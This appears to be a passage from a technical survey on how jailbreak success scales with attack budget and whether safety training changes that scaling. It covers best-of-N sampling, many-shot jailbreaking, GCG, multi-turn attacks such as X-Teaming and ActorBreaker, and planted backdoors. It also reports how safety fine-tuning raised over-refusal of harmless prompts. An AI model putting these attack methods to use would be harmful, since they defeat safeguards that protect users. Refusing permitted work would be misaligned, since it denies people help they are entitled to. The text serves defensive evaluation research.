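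Unbroken requests cause a separate problem. Their records contain no successes to draw, so they can't be used to determine how small the success rate θ is for those requests. Hughes and colleagues gave each one a small random θ below the lowest observed rate. When they forecast 10,000 text attempts from 1,000, this reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For image attacks, the same adjustment overestimated success by 32 points on Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

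Bootstrapping can also measure uncertainty. The tester draws a new list of requests with replacement, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms an interval. Zhang, Liu and colleagues redrew both requests and attempts 10,000 times and got an interval of 51% to 70% around their 67% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B. The interval extends further below 67% than above it, probably because when a request succeeds only once in 100 attempts, redrawing those attempts with replacement misses that success 37% of the time.

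Making more attempts per request doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing few requests. With 159 requests, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even after 10,000 attempts on each request. If only three requests remain unbroken, the unbroken share is 1.9%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 5.4%. An exponent fitted to the success curve at such large budgets therefore depends on a handful of requests.

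*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of false confidence. Researchers often fit a straight line to a success curve on logarithmic axes, but all the points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution, as SABER does. They also direct more attempts to the hardest requests, which affect the forecast most. They can do this because their method allows the number of attempts to vary by request.

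### Attackers who learn from refusals

All of these estimators treat attempts as interchangeable, but attempts in an adaptive attack are not. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive attacks from their method.

Suppose an attacker always fails four times, learns from the refusals and succeeds on the fifth attempt. The subset formula gives a success rate of 20% for one attempt and 60% for three, although the true rate is zero for both. It counts sets such as the second, third and fifth attempts as successes, but the fifth attempt succeeded only because the attacker had learned from all four failures.

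A tester can measure such an attacker by running the whole attack several times on each request, clearing the attacker's memory between runs, and recording how many calls each run took to succeed. The share of runs that succeed within N calls estimates the success rate for that budget. If the runs are independent, the subset formula can then estimate success over several complete runs. If the attacker keeps its memory between runs, the whole series counts as one run.

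### What a comparable result must report

A report should first give the attack's full budget, including the limits on turns, retries per turn, restarts, plans and total calls to the target model. It should also give the stopping rule, what the attacker remembers between attempts, and the number of calls to attacking models and judges. A single total isn't enough, as Nguyen and colleagues show. On Vicuna-7B, a rewriting attack beat the nested-fiction attack by 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five replies and the rewriting attack was cut from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. A useful baseline is to send the unchanged request as many times as the attack sends its own prompts.

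A report should state the judge's exact model, instructions, temperature and threshold, along with the definition of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) measures the false positive rate, among other things, because false positives directly inflate attack success. At large N, testers should measure that rate on replies from the actual attack and target, including replies to the hardest requests. They should also check the final verdict on each request, as well as the verdicts on individual replies. If the judge also guides the attack, a separate judge should score the results.

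For each request, the report should list the number of attempts and successes, including requests for which no attempt succeeded. Other researchers can then calculate ASR@N for smaller budgets or fit a different model. For adaptive attacks, they also need the order of the attempts and the boundaries between runs. If the replies are saved, researchers can apply a new judge without repeating the attack, although they can't tell what would have happened if an attack that stopped early had continued. For best-of-N sampling, the share of distinct replies helps show whether the attempts really differed.

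Testers should report the success rate with a confidence interval that accounts for both the choice of requests and the randomness of the attempts. When two models face the same requests, testers should use the same resampled requests for both and report an interval for the difference. If they compare exponents, they should also report the range of N used for the fit and how many requests were still unbroken at the largest N.

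## Whether safety training changes the exponent or only the level

A drop in the single-attempt success rate is weak evidence about the hardest requests, which determine success at large budgets. Safety training could reduce θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by the same factor for every request. It could also spread the values of θ further apart or bring some of them to zero. Each of these changes would produce a different curve of success rate against attack budget.

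### Three effects on a success curve

Let S(N) be the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts on a model before some round of safety training. When θ is small, the chance that all N attempts fail depends only on the product of θ and N, so dividing every θ by ten turns the curve into S(N/10). If the old curve was a power law, C · N^(−α), the new one is

C · (N/10)^(−α) = 10^α · C · N^(−α).

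The constant has grown but the exponent has not changed. Ten times the budget takes the attacker back to the old success rate.

To change the exponent, training has to cut θ by a larger factor on harder requests. Suppose it squares every θ, so that 10% becomes 1%, 1% becomes 0.01% and 0.1% becomes 0.0001%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the exponent depends on how many requests have θ near zero. If the share of requests with θ below a small value t was c · t^α before training, it is c · t^(α/2) afterwards, because the requests now below t are those that were below √t. The exponent has halved, so an attacker who needed N attempts now needs roughly N².

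If training instead reduces θ to exactly zero for a share π of the requests and leaves the rest unchanged, the unbroken share becomes π + (1 − π) · S(N), and the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π.

The table gives approximate success rates for each effect, applied to the list of requests from the Beta model with α = 0.4 and β = 4.

| Attempts | Before training | Every θ divided by ten | Every θ squared | θ = 0 on a fifth of requests |
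|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| 100 | 73% | 40% | 36% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 73% | 57% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 73% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 96% | 83% | 79% |

Dividing every θ by ten looks like the best defence at one attempt and the worst at 100,000, while setting θ to zero for a fifth of the requests goes from worst to best.

Reducing θ by different factors on different requests doesn't by itself change the exponent. If training divides θ by 10 on some requests and by 1,000 on others, regardless of how hard they were to begin with, the new curve is an average of S(N/10) and S(N/1,000). At large N both fall as N^(−α), so the average does too. To change the exponent, training has to reduce θ by a larger factor on requests where θ was already smaller. If training hardens only the easy requests, attack success starts lower, then climbs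 more steeply to about where it would have been without the training.

The measured exponent can also change when training changes only the level, because real curves may bend. On Qwen2.5-7B, Biroli found a local exponent of 0.24 at 100 attempts and 0.53 at 1,000. If training divided every θ on that model by ten, a researcher comparing the two versions at 1,000 attempts would see the exponent drop from 0.53 to 0.24. A safer test is to slide the trained model's curve along the logarithmic budget axis. If it lands on the untrained model's curve, training has changed only the level.

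### Many-shot jailbreaking

The belief that safety training changes only the level comes largely from work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker puts many examples of compliance into one long prompt before the real request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested the attack on several models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. On Claude 2.0, it failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

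To follow the attack even where it rarely succeeded, they measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful reply, instead of counting successes. Averaged over requests, the negative logarithm of that probability followed

−log P(harmful reply) ≈ C · n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets the level and α sets how fast the model picks up the pattern. K is what remains of the left side however long the prompt gets, so a K above zero keeps the reply from ever becoming certain.

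Suppose C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 100 examples the right side is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 400 examples to get the same probability. If training halves α instead, the attacker needs 10,000.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised C but did not lower α. They then trained a model directly against the attack by fine-tuning it on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. This made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but each added example helped the attacker about as much as before.

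Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, using a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result. The result was qualitatively the same even when such prompts made up as much as half of the training mix. K did not shift significantly in any of this training either.

Anil and colleagues also found a reason to expect that the exponent will be hard to change through training. Models' learning of harmless tasks from examples in the prompt follows the same kind of power law, so the attack may depend on an ability that developers want to keep. Changing the level alone may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but the researchers were able to lower the level again by combining the attack with a second jailbreak.

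A later experiment, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), reached a different result. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, mixing many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply with ordinary conversations and harmless pattern-learning tasks. Half of the attacks used the model's own speaker labels. The other half used invented labels, as an attacker would have to if the developer stripped the real ones from user input.

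They plotted the logarithm of the average negative log-probability per token against the logarithm of the number of examples. A downward slope means more examples help the attacker, and a slope of zero means they make no difference. The table gives the slopes for attacks with invented labels.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | −0.022 | −0.013 |
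| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults to the user | −0.013 | +0.005 |

On three of the four sets, further examples stopped helping. Fine-tuning also improved the models' written replies. With 48 examples and the model's own labels, two judge models rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies to the insult prompts as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after fine-tuning. On the harmful questions from the training source, the share rated appropriate rose from about 55% to 98%. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a harmless task from examples, but judges preferred the original's style in ordinary conversation.

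Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the attacks with invented labels in their training data. Without these, they say, fine-tuning does not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on prompts with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested with at most 48, so their training data covered every prompt length in the test. The slope might turn downward again on longer prompts.

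By extending the line for the training source, the researchers estimate that attacks would begin to work at about 256 examples. They could not check this because the prompt would be about four times longer than the model's 8,192-token limit. They argue that training on longer attacks might fix any such failure.

Neither experiment repeated an attempt, so both bear on repeated attempts only by analogy. A change of level in the many-shot law also need not be a change of level in the law for repeated attempts. Suppose that the chance of success on a request is e^(−E), and that training doubles C in the many-shot law for every request, with K = 0. This doubles E at any given prompt length, which squares the chance of success. The chance falls by a factor of about 7 for a request with E = 2, and by a factor of about 150 for one with E = 5. Training that changes only the level in the many-shot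 law would therefore halve the exponent for an attacker who repeatedly sends prompts of that length.

Conversely, adding the same constant to K for every request would change the limit of the many-shot curve but only the level of the repeated-attempt curve. Anil and colleagues report averages over requests, which don't show whether training raised C evenly, so their finding can't be used to predict either outcome for best-of-N sampling.

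### Compute for attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the attacker's budget in computation instead of attempts. They used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current model, adds the attacked examples to the training data, trains the model on that data, and repeats. Nearly all their targets were classifiers, such as models that decide whether an email is spam. An attack succeeded if a short string added to the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The one test on models that write replies to harmful questions involved no adversarial training.

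On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. But the success rate still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute.

The researchers also asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer trains longer. The required computation grew as D^s, where D is the computation used for adversarial training, and s was below 1 at every model size. With s = 0.5, for example, four times as much adversarial training would require only twice as much computation from the attacker. This compares rates of growth, so it does not mean that attacking takes less computation in total than training.

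The number s measures how far training moves one point on the success curve, the budget at which the attack reaches 2% success. It is not the curve's exponent, and it would be the same whether training moved the rest of the curve by the same factor or a different one.

Larger models were harder to attack after the same relative amount of training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested part of this idea in a preregistered reanalysis of their data. Canale examined how much adversarial training was needed to reduce one fixed attack's success rate to 10% on models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

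On the spam task, the computation required grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The share of pretraining computation this represented fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the estimated exponent ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

These exponents may be too low, because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which probably overstated how much training small models needed. For the four sizes that shared a training recipe, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale uses N for model size, so the result describes how the training needed to resist a fixed attack changes as models grow, not what happens as attempts accumulate.

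Another part of the reanalysis is more relevant to persistent attackers. Some of the classifiers were trained only against random strings, with new strings drawn for each try, which is a simple form of best-of-N sampling. None of these classifiers reached the 10% target against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string. GCG's lowest success rates against them were 15% to 35%.

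Canale also tested chat models with a planted backdoor, a phrase that makes the model give a fixed hostile reply. Safety training that included the phrase removed the behaviour at all five model sizes with 128 to 256 examples, but when the training left the phrase out, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. A planted phrase is artificial, but it illustrates how training can leave θ almost unchanged for a kind of attack that its data do not cover. An attacker with a large and varied budget has more chances to find such an attack.

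### Circuit breakers under best-of-N sampling

The remaining evidence comes from repeated attempts at the same requests. Circuit-breaker training acts on a model's internal activations, teaching the model to derail its output when they resemble those that accompany harmful text. Hughes and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, on a version of Llama 3 8B with this training. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

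These two figures alone can't show whether circuit breakers changed the level, the exponent or both. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted, −log(ASR) = a N^(−b), the two success rates correspond to −log(ASR) values of 0.65 and 0.06. Suppose that circuit breakers changed only the level, and that b was between 0.28 and 0.39, the values implied by the published points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The training would then have divided every θ by 400 to 4,500, and the ordinary model would have reached 52% after 2 to 24 attempts. If the training also flattened the curve, a smaller change of level would explain the same two figures.

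In a comment on their work, the researchers say that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit" compared with Llama 3, whereas Anil and colleagues' training against many-shot attacks did not change it. They add that training directly on best-of-N prompts might not change it either.

The ordinary Llama model is a poor baseline for judging a small difference in slope, because its curve departs from a power law. When a curve bends, changing only its level also changes its slope over the same range of attempts.

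The order in which requests broke gives separate evidence that circuit breakers did more than divide every θ by the same number. The rank correlation between requests' difficulty on the circuit-breaker model and on the other models was only 0.3 to 0.5, against 0.6 to 0.8 for most other pairs. Ties among the 48% of requests that never broke may have lowered these figures, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also left half of the requests unbroken. Circuit breakers seem to have made some requests much harder to break and others only a little harder. It is unknown whether the reduction in θ was larger on requests that were already difficult, as a lasting change of exponent requires.

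Hughes and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests within 6,000 attempts. After the researchers modified the attack by changing the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the conversation), it succeeded on 67%. In many of these cases Cygnet cut its reply short, but only after giving some harmful information.

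### Base and instruction-tuned models

Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training, which included both instruction-following and safety training, by measuring the effective barrier E = −ln θ. Dividing θ by the same factor for every request adds a constant to every barrier, which raises their mean without changing their standard deviation. A change in how unequal the requests are changes the standard deviation.

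The mean barrier rose from 0.72 before post-training to 4.40 after it, so the median θ fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The spread of the barrier also rose, from 0.32 to 1.76. Before post-training, about two thirds of the requests had a θ between 35% and 67%, roughly a twofold range. Afterwards, the same proportion had a θ between 0.2% and 7%, a range of more than thirtyfold.

The next table separates the effect of the higher mean from the effect of the wider spread. It is calculated from the fitted means and spreads, assuming the barriers follow a bell curve, and includes a hypothetical model with the higher mean and the base model's narrow spread.

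| Attempts | Base model | Higher mean, same spread | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 12% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 70% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

The higher mean provides nearly all the protection at small budgets. It is equivalent to dividing every θ by about 40, so an attacker can undo it with 40 times as many attempts. The wider spread helps the attacker at first, but by 100 attempts it has begun to help the defender, and at 1,000 it accounts for almost all the requests that remain unbroken.

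This is the most direct evidence that post-training can change how success grows, but it comes from one pair of models and can't isolate safety training from everything else that turns a base model into an assistant. Biroli also tuned the strength of the random noise he added to each request towards a jailbreak rate of 1% to 5%. The strength therefore differed between models, and the two versions may not have faced the same attack.

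The fitted barriers also come from the lenient judge, whose flags were mostly wrong in Biroli's audit of a smaller Qwen model. Using a stricter judge raised the barriers, but Biroli compares the base and instruction-tuned versions only with the lenient one.

Only some of the other instruction-tuned models had a wide spread. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar mean barriers, at 3.03 and 2.75, but their spreads were 0.69 and 1.89. If the fits are right, first attempts should succeed more often against Llama than against Gemma, but more requests should still be unsuccessful against Llama after a thousand attempts. Biroli notes that Llama's developers used preference training on fixed pairs, while Gemma's used reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. He leaves open how a training method affects the barriers, and without results for the base versions of these two models, the difference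 could also come from pretraining.

### Training a model to discard its own unsafe text

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to abandon a harmful reply partway through by emitting a special reset token and starting again. The software removes everything up to the reset before the user sees the reply, but the discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new one. This "backtracking" is unrelated to the attacker's trick of deleting refused turns.

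Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe reply and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe reply, but was not rewarded for producing the unsafe beginning. Preference training then taught it to prefer replies that reset over complete unsafe replies, and safe replies over ones that reset needlessly. Only the second stage made much difference. On safety tests, Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of replies after the first stage and 49.9% after the second.

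The team compared each model with a baseline trained on the same data without resets. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts and used a safety classifier to judge the replies. They also sampled replies to each prompt repeatedly at temperature 1 and counted the prompts with at least one unsafe reply.

| Model | One reply, most likely tokens | One reply, temperature 1 | Ten replies, temperature 1 |
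|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, baseline | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

They conclude that the models with resets are "asymptotically" safer because their unsafe rates grew much more slowly with the number of replies. But a change in level alone would also slow the growth, so another step is needed to tell whether the exponent changed.

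An unsafe reply now requires the model to begin one and then fail to reset. If it begins with probability q and resets with probability r, θ is roughly q(1 − r). If r were the same for every prompt, resets would divide every θ by the same number. For Llama, the fall from 14.4% to 2.8% at one reply would correspond to an r of about 80%, which would divide θ by about five.

A Beta distribution matched to the baseline's rates at one and ten replies implies that, if θ were divided uniformly by five, about 23% of prompts would produce an unsafe reply within ten tries on Llama. The measured figure was 16%. The same calculation for Gemma gives nearly 50%, compared with a measured 39%. Success therefore grew more slowly over repeated tries than a uniform division would predict, which suggests that the remaining failures fell on fewer prompts. Perhaps the models recognised blatantly unsafe text more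 reliably than borderline text.

The difference is modest and depends on the assumed distribution. Ten replies are far too few to establish an exponent, let alone show whether success eventually levels off. False positives could account for some of the growth in all four rows. The test did make actual repeated attempts, but it reused unchanged prompts, without the random variations that make best-of-N sampling effective.

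Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, including an adaptive version of GCG that searched for a string that would both produce harmful text and prevent a reset. It could use up to an hour on a high-end chip per prompt, about four times the usual amount for GCG. Against Llama with resets, standard GCG succeeded on 16.5% of prompts, compared with 62.5% for the baseline, and the adaptive version succeeded on 21.0%, compared with 73.0%.

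The larger search therefore gained little on this model, and on Gemma with resets the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one (27.5% compared with 32.0%). This is only indirect evidence about repeated sampling, because the adaptive attack had a different objective and used its extra steps to search for one string rather than to make more independent attempts.

AutoDAN, which rewrites handmade jailbreak prompts, succeeded more often than the adaptive attack. It worked on 37.0% of prompts for Llama with resets and 60.0% for Gemma. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that its long prompts were very different from anything in the training data. Llama reset more often under AutoDAN (in 84.5% of replies) than under either version of GCG, yet AutoDAN succeeded more often.

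## Training on multi-turn attack dialogues and its results at fixed budgets

Safety training tends to protect a model less against attacks unlike its training data, much of which is single prompts. Several teams have therefore fine-tuned models on multi-turn attack dialogues paired with safe replies. In most published tests, these models resist multi-turn attacks much better than before, but researchers usually report the attack success rate at only one budget.

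### Making the dialogues

In the usual method, an automated attacker talks to a target model until it gets a harmful reply. A program then replaces that reply with a safe one, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the edited dialogue.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built a dataset called SafeMTData. Their attack, ActorBreaker (some papers use its earlier name, ActorAttack), approaches a harmful request through people, books or organisations connected with it. They started from 600 harmful instructions, used a judge to find the first harmful reply in each attack conversation, and put a refusal at that point. This produced 1,680 dialogues.

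XGuard-Train, the dataset that Rahman and colleagues built with X-Teaming, is much larger. They wrote two to five attack plans for each of 10,000 harmful requests and ran the attacks against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When an attack succeeded, a language model rewrote the final reply as a refusal that explained why the request was unsafe and fit the rest of the conversation. The dataset contains 30,695 dialogues, averaging about five turns each.

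*RED QUEEN* (2024) uses 40 fixed scenarios instead of a planning model. In each, the user claims to want to stop someone else from doing harm. Combining the scenarios with 14 categories of harmful action gave 56,000 attack examples. The paper's defence, Red Queen Guard, uses preference training. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this defence with 11,200 pairs of replies, taking the safe replies from a large Llama model.

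To keep the model from refusing harmless requests, Rahman's team mixed one part general instruction data with two parts attack dialogues.

### Which turns carry the training signal

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every reply that counts towards the loss. XGuard-Train's rewriting step changes only the last reply. Because X-Teaming counts only a score of 5 as success, an earlier reply may have scored 4, meaning it contained prohibited content but did not fully meet the request. Training reinforces such replies if they count towards the loss, but if only the final refusal counts, the model isn't trained to stop earlier. SafeMTData reduces this problem by placing the refusal at the first harmful reply.

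Training a model to refuse at the right point in a dialogue doesn't directly teach it to withstand retries. If an attacker deletes the refusal and rewords the last message, the model's resistance depends on how well the refusal it learned generalizes to the new wording.

Only a successful attack produces a harmful reply to replace, so the training data has no corrected replies for requests that the attacker could not break. These are the hardest requests, which determine attack success at large budgets. The effect of leaving them out may be small for XGuard-Train, because X-Teaming, with up to ten plans per request, broke 87% to 98% of HarmBench requests on the three models that supplied the dialogues.

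Miah and colleagues instead take a training example from every turn. They collected 4,000 conversations from five attacks: Crescendo, ActorBreaker, Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ICON, which hides the request in a forged document. A five-turn conversation becomes five examples, each ending with a different user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled whether the model should answer, answer within limits or decline in each example. The model sees many early turns where it should answer, so it learns when to stop answering as well as how to refuse.

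The training data also includes 2,400 harmless dialogues on ordinary topics and 600 on sensitive ones. Some of the sensitive dialogues move step by step towards a question that sounds dangerous but is safe to answer, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every escalation as an attack.

### Training a model to assess the conversation

The model Miah's team trained writes a hidden assessment before each reply. In it, the model lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as a false claim of authority or a gradual narrowing towards a harmful topic. It then scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation from 1 to 10, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5 that determines the action.

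Supervised fine-tuning on about 12,500 examples first teaches the model to write the assessment and act on it. In reinforcement learning on another 5,700, the model then writes eight outputs for each example and is rewarded for accurate risk scores, correctly identified signs and replies that suit the right action. The penalty for a risk score one step too low is twice that for one a step too high. For a harmless request, a flat refusal is penalized as much as a harmful answer, which discourages the model from refusing whenever it is in doubt.

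Under attack, the finished model answered 97% of first messages normally and declined 76% of seventh messages. But an attacker can easily remove some of the evidence the model uses. The scoring instructions treat repeated rewording after a refusal as a strong sign of an attack, and deleting the refusals from the conversation removes that sign.

### Results for SafeMTData and XGuard-Train

Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B against ActorBreaker, allowing up to three conversations per request with at most five messages each. The attack succeeded on 78.0% of requests before supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData and 32.0% after. Circuit-breaker training cut the rate to 16.5% with the same dialogues and to 28.0% with single-turn data alone, so the training method mattered at least as much as the multi-turn data.

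This is an easy test because ActorBreaker also generated the training dialogues. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried two attacks that had not been used to generate the data. On Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData lowered Crescendo's success rate from 34% to 8% and the Red Queen attack's from 25% to 0.5%. The training did not protect against X-Teaming, which was also not used to generate the data and has the most elaborate search of the three. When Rahman and colleagues ran it against their own SafeMTData-trained version of the same model, it succeeded on 91.8% of requests, compared with 85.5% on the original.

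They also compared the two datasets on Llama-3.1-8B. In the text of their paper, X-Teaming succeeds on 80.5% of requests against a model trained on ordinary data alone, 49.1% with SafeMTData added and 22.6% with 14,000 XGuard-Train dialogues added. ActorBreaker's success rates, in the same order, were 44.0%, 8.9% and 18.9%. Each dataset worked better than the other against the attack that had generated it. Rahman's team attributed SafeMTData's lead on ActorBreaker to overfitting, but XGuard-Train has the same advantage against X-Teaming. XGuard-Train also supplied over eight times as many dialogues as SafeMTData, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or variety helped.

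The X-Teaming figures for Llama are uncertain. A results table in the same paper gives 93.7% for SafeMTData and 52.2% for XGuard-Train, but both come from a larger search with up to 50 plans, while the same 80.5% baseline comes from the standard search. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B are easier to interpret because all three models were tested with the standard search. X-Teaming succeeded on 79.2% of requests against the model trained without attack dialogues, 77.4% with SafeMTData and 40.9% with XGuard-Train. XGuard-Train therefore helps considerably against X-Teaming at a fixed budget, although the size of the benefit on Llama is unclear.

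### Seven attacks on one model

Miah's team ran the broadest comparison, testing seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different defences, using 120 harmful requests kept out of training. Most attacks had three conversations or parallel searches per request, while ICON had up to six attempts and AMA, an attack based on analogies, had up to nine. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded. STAIR, an earlier defence, also trains the model to reason before replying, but its training data contained no multi-turn attacks.

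| Attack | No defence | XGuard-Train | Red Queen Guard | STAIR | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 45.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 1.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 24.2 | 20.0 |
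| AMA | 48.3 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Average | 74.9 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 |

The new defence had the lowest average attack success rate, at 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for STAIR, the best earlier defence. None of its training dialogues came from Foot-in-the-Door or AMA, but it cut Foot-in-the-Door's success rate from 80.8% to 20.0% and AMA's from 48.3% to 19.2%. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the rates were 35.0% and 29.2%, so reinforcement learning also helped against unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the same training method lowered the seven-attack average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

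Training on attack dialogues clearly helped against the attacks that produced them, but against new ones the defence did little better than STAIR, which was trained on single prompts. Across the five attacks in the training data, the new defence averaged 12.5% and STAIR 35.2%. Across the other two, the averages were 19.6% and 22.1%, and the difference on AMA was a single request.

The older defences also did worse here than in their original tests. *RED QUEEN* reports that Red Queen Guard held the Red Queen attack's success rate below 1%, but the seven attacks here averaged 37.5% against it. Supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData held the Red Queen attack to 0.5% on Llama-3-8B, so a low rate against that attack is weak evidence of general protection. X-Teaming succeeded 58.3% of the time against the XGuard-Train model with only three plans, far above the 22.6% that Rahman's team reported, though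 the two tests used different judge models and starting models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can make such a model look safe largely by sending attack prompts to different experts, without fully correcting the ones that produce harmful replies. On OLMoE, a small open model, the share of harmless replies to one single-turn attack reached 99% after fine-tuning, but fell to 61% when they forced the model to use the routing it had before fine-tuning.

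The RASA method keeps the routing fixed while retraining the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, then adjusts the router separately. When the original routing was restored, the share of harmless replies fell only from 100% to 94%.

RASA-MT, the multi-turn version of RASA, trains on X-Teaming dialogues with a refusal as the final reply. It makes corrections only at the final turn because the earlier turns look harmless individually. Under X-Teaming attacks, the original OLMoE stayed harmless on none of the test cases, OLMoE with single-turn RASA on 20%, and OLMoE with RASA-MT on 45% to 55%. About half of the attacks still worked against RASA-MT, even though its training data came from the same attack method.

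Fixed conversations were easier to resist than adaptive attacks. After RASA training on recorded human attacks, 68% of OLMoE's replies to unseen recordings were harmless, up from 18%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main remaining difficulty is an attacker who adapts, more than the number of turns. But the two tests used different attackers and training dialogues, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of adaptation.

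### Over-refusal and general ability

A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Lu and colleagues measured this with PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They trained three models on SafeMTData with supervised fine-tuning and with preference training, for which they wrote harmful replies to serve as the rejected option. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

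| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 57.3 | 41.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.0 | 58.7 | 37.7 | 26.3 |

X-Boundary, the paper's own method, moves the model's internal representations of harmful requests further from those of harmless but sensitive ones. On Llama, it reduced the attack success rate to 16.5% for ActorBreaker and 10% for Crescendo. These rates were about as low as with supervised fine-tuning, but the model refused half as many harmless prompts.

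The Llama results suggest that supervised fine-tuning mostly made the model more cautious in general. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of refusing a harmless prompt by about 8.5, but divided the odds of a successful attack by only about six. Attack success rates fell from 58.5% to 19.5% for ActorBreaker and from 34% to 8% for Crescendo. If caution rose equally on every request, the change was purely general, but averages over many prompts can't show whether it did.

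General ability declined less, with some exceptions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 59% to 54% and Mistral's from 35% to 27%. In the tests by Rahman's team, adding SafeMTData lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on school math problems from 70% to 33%, while XGuard-Train lowered it only to 63%.

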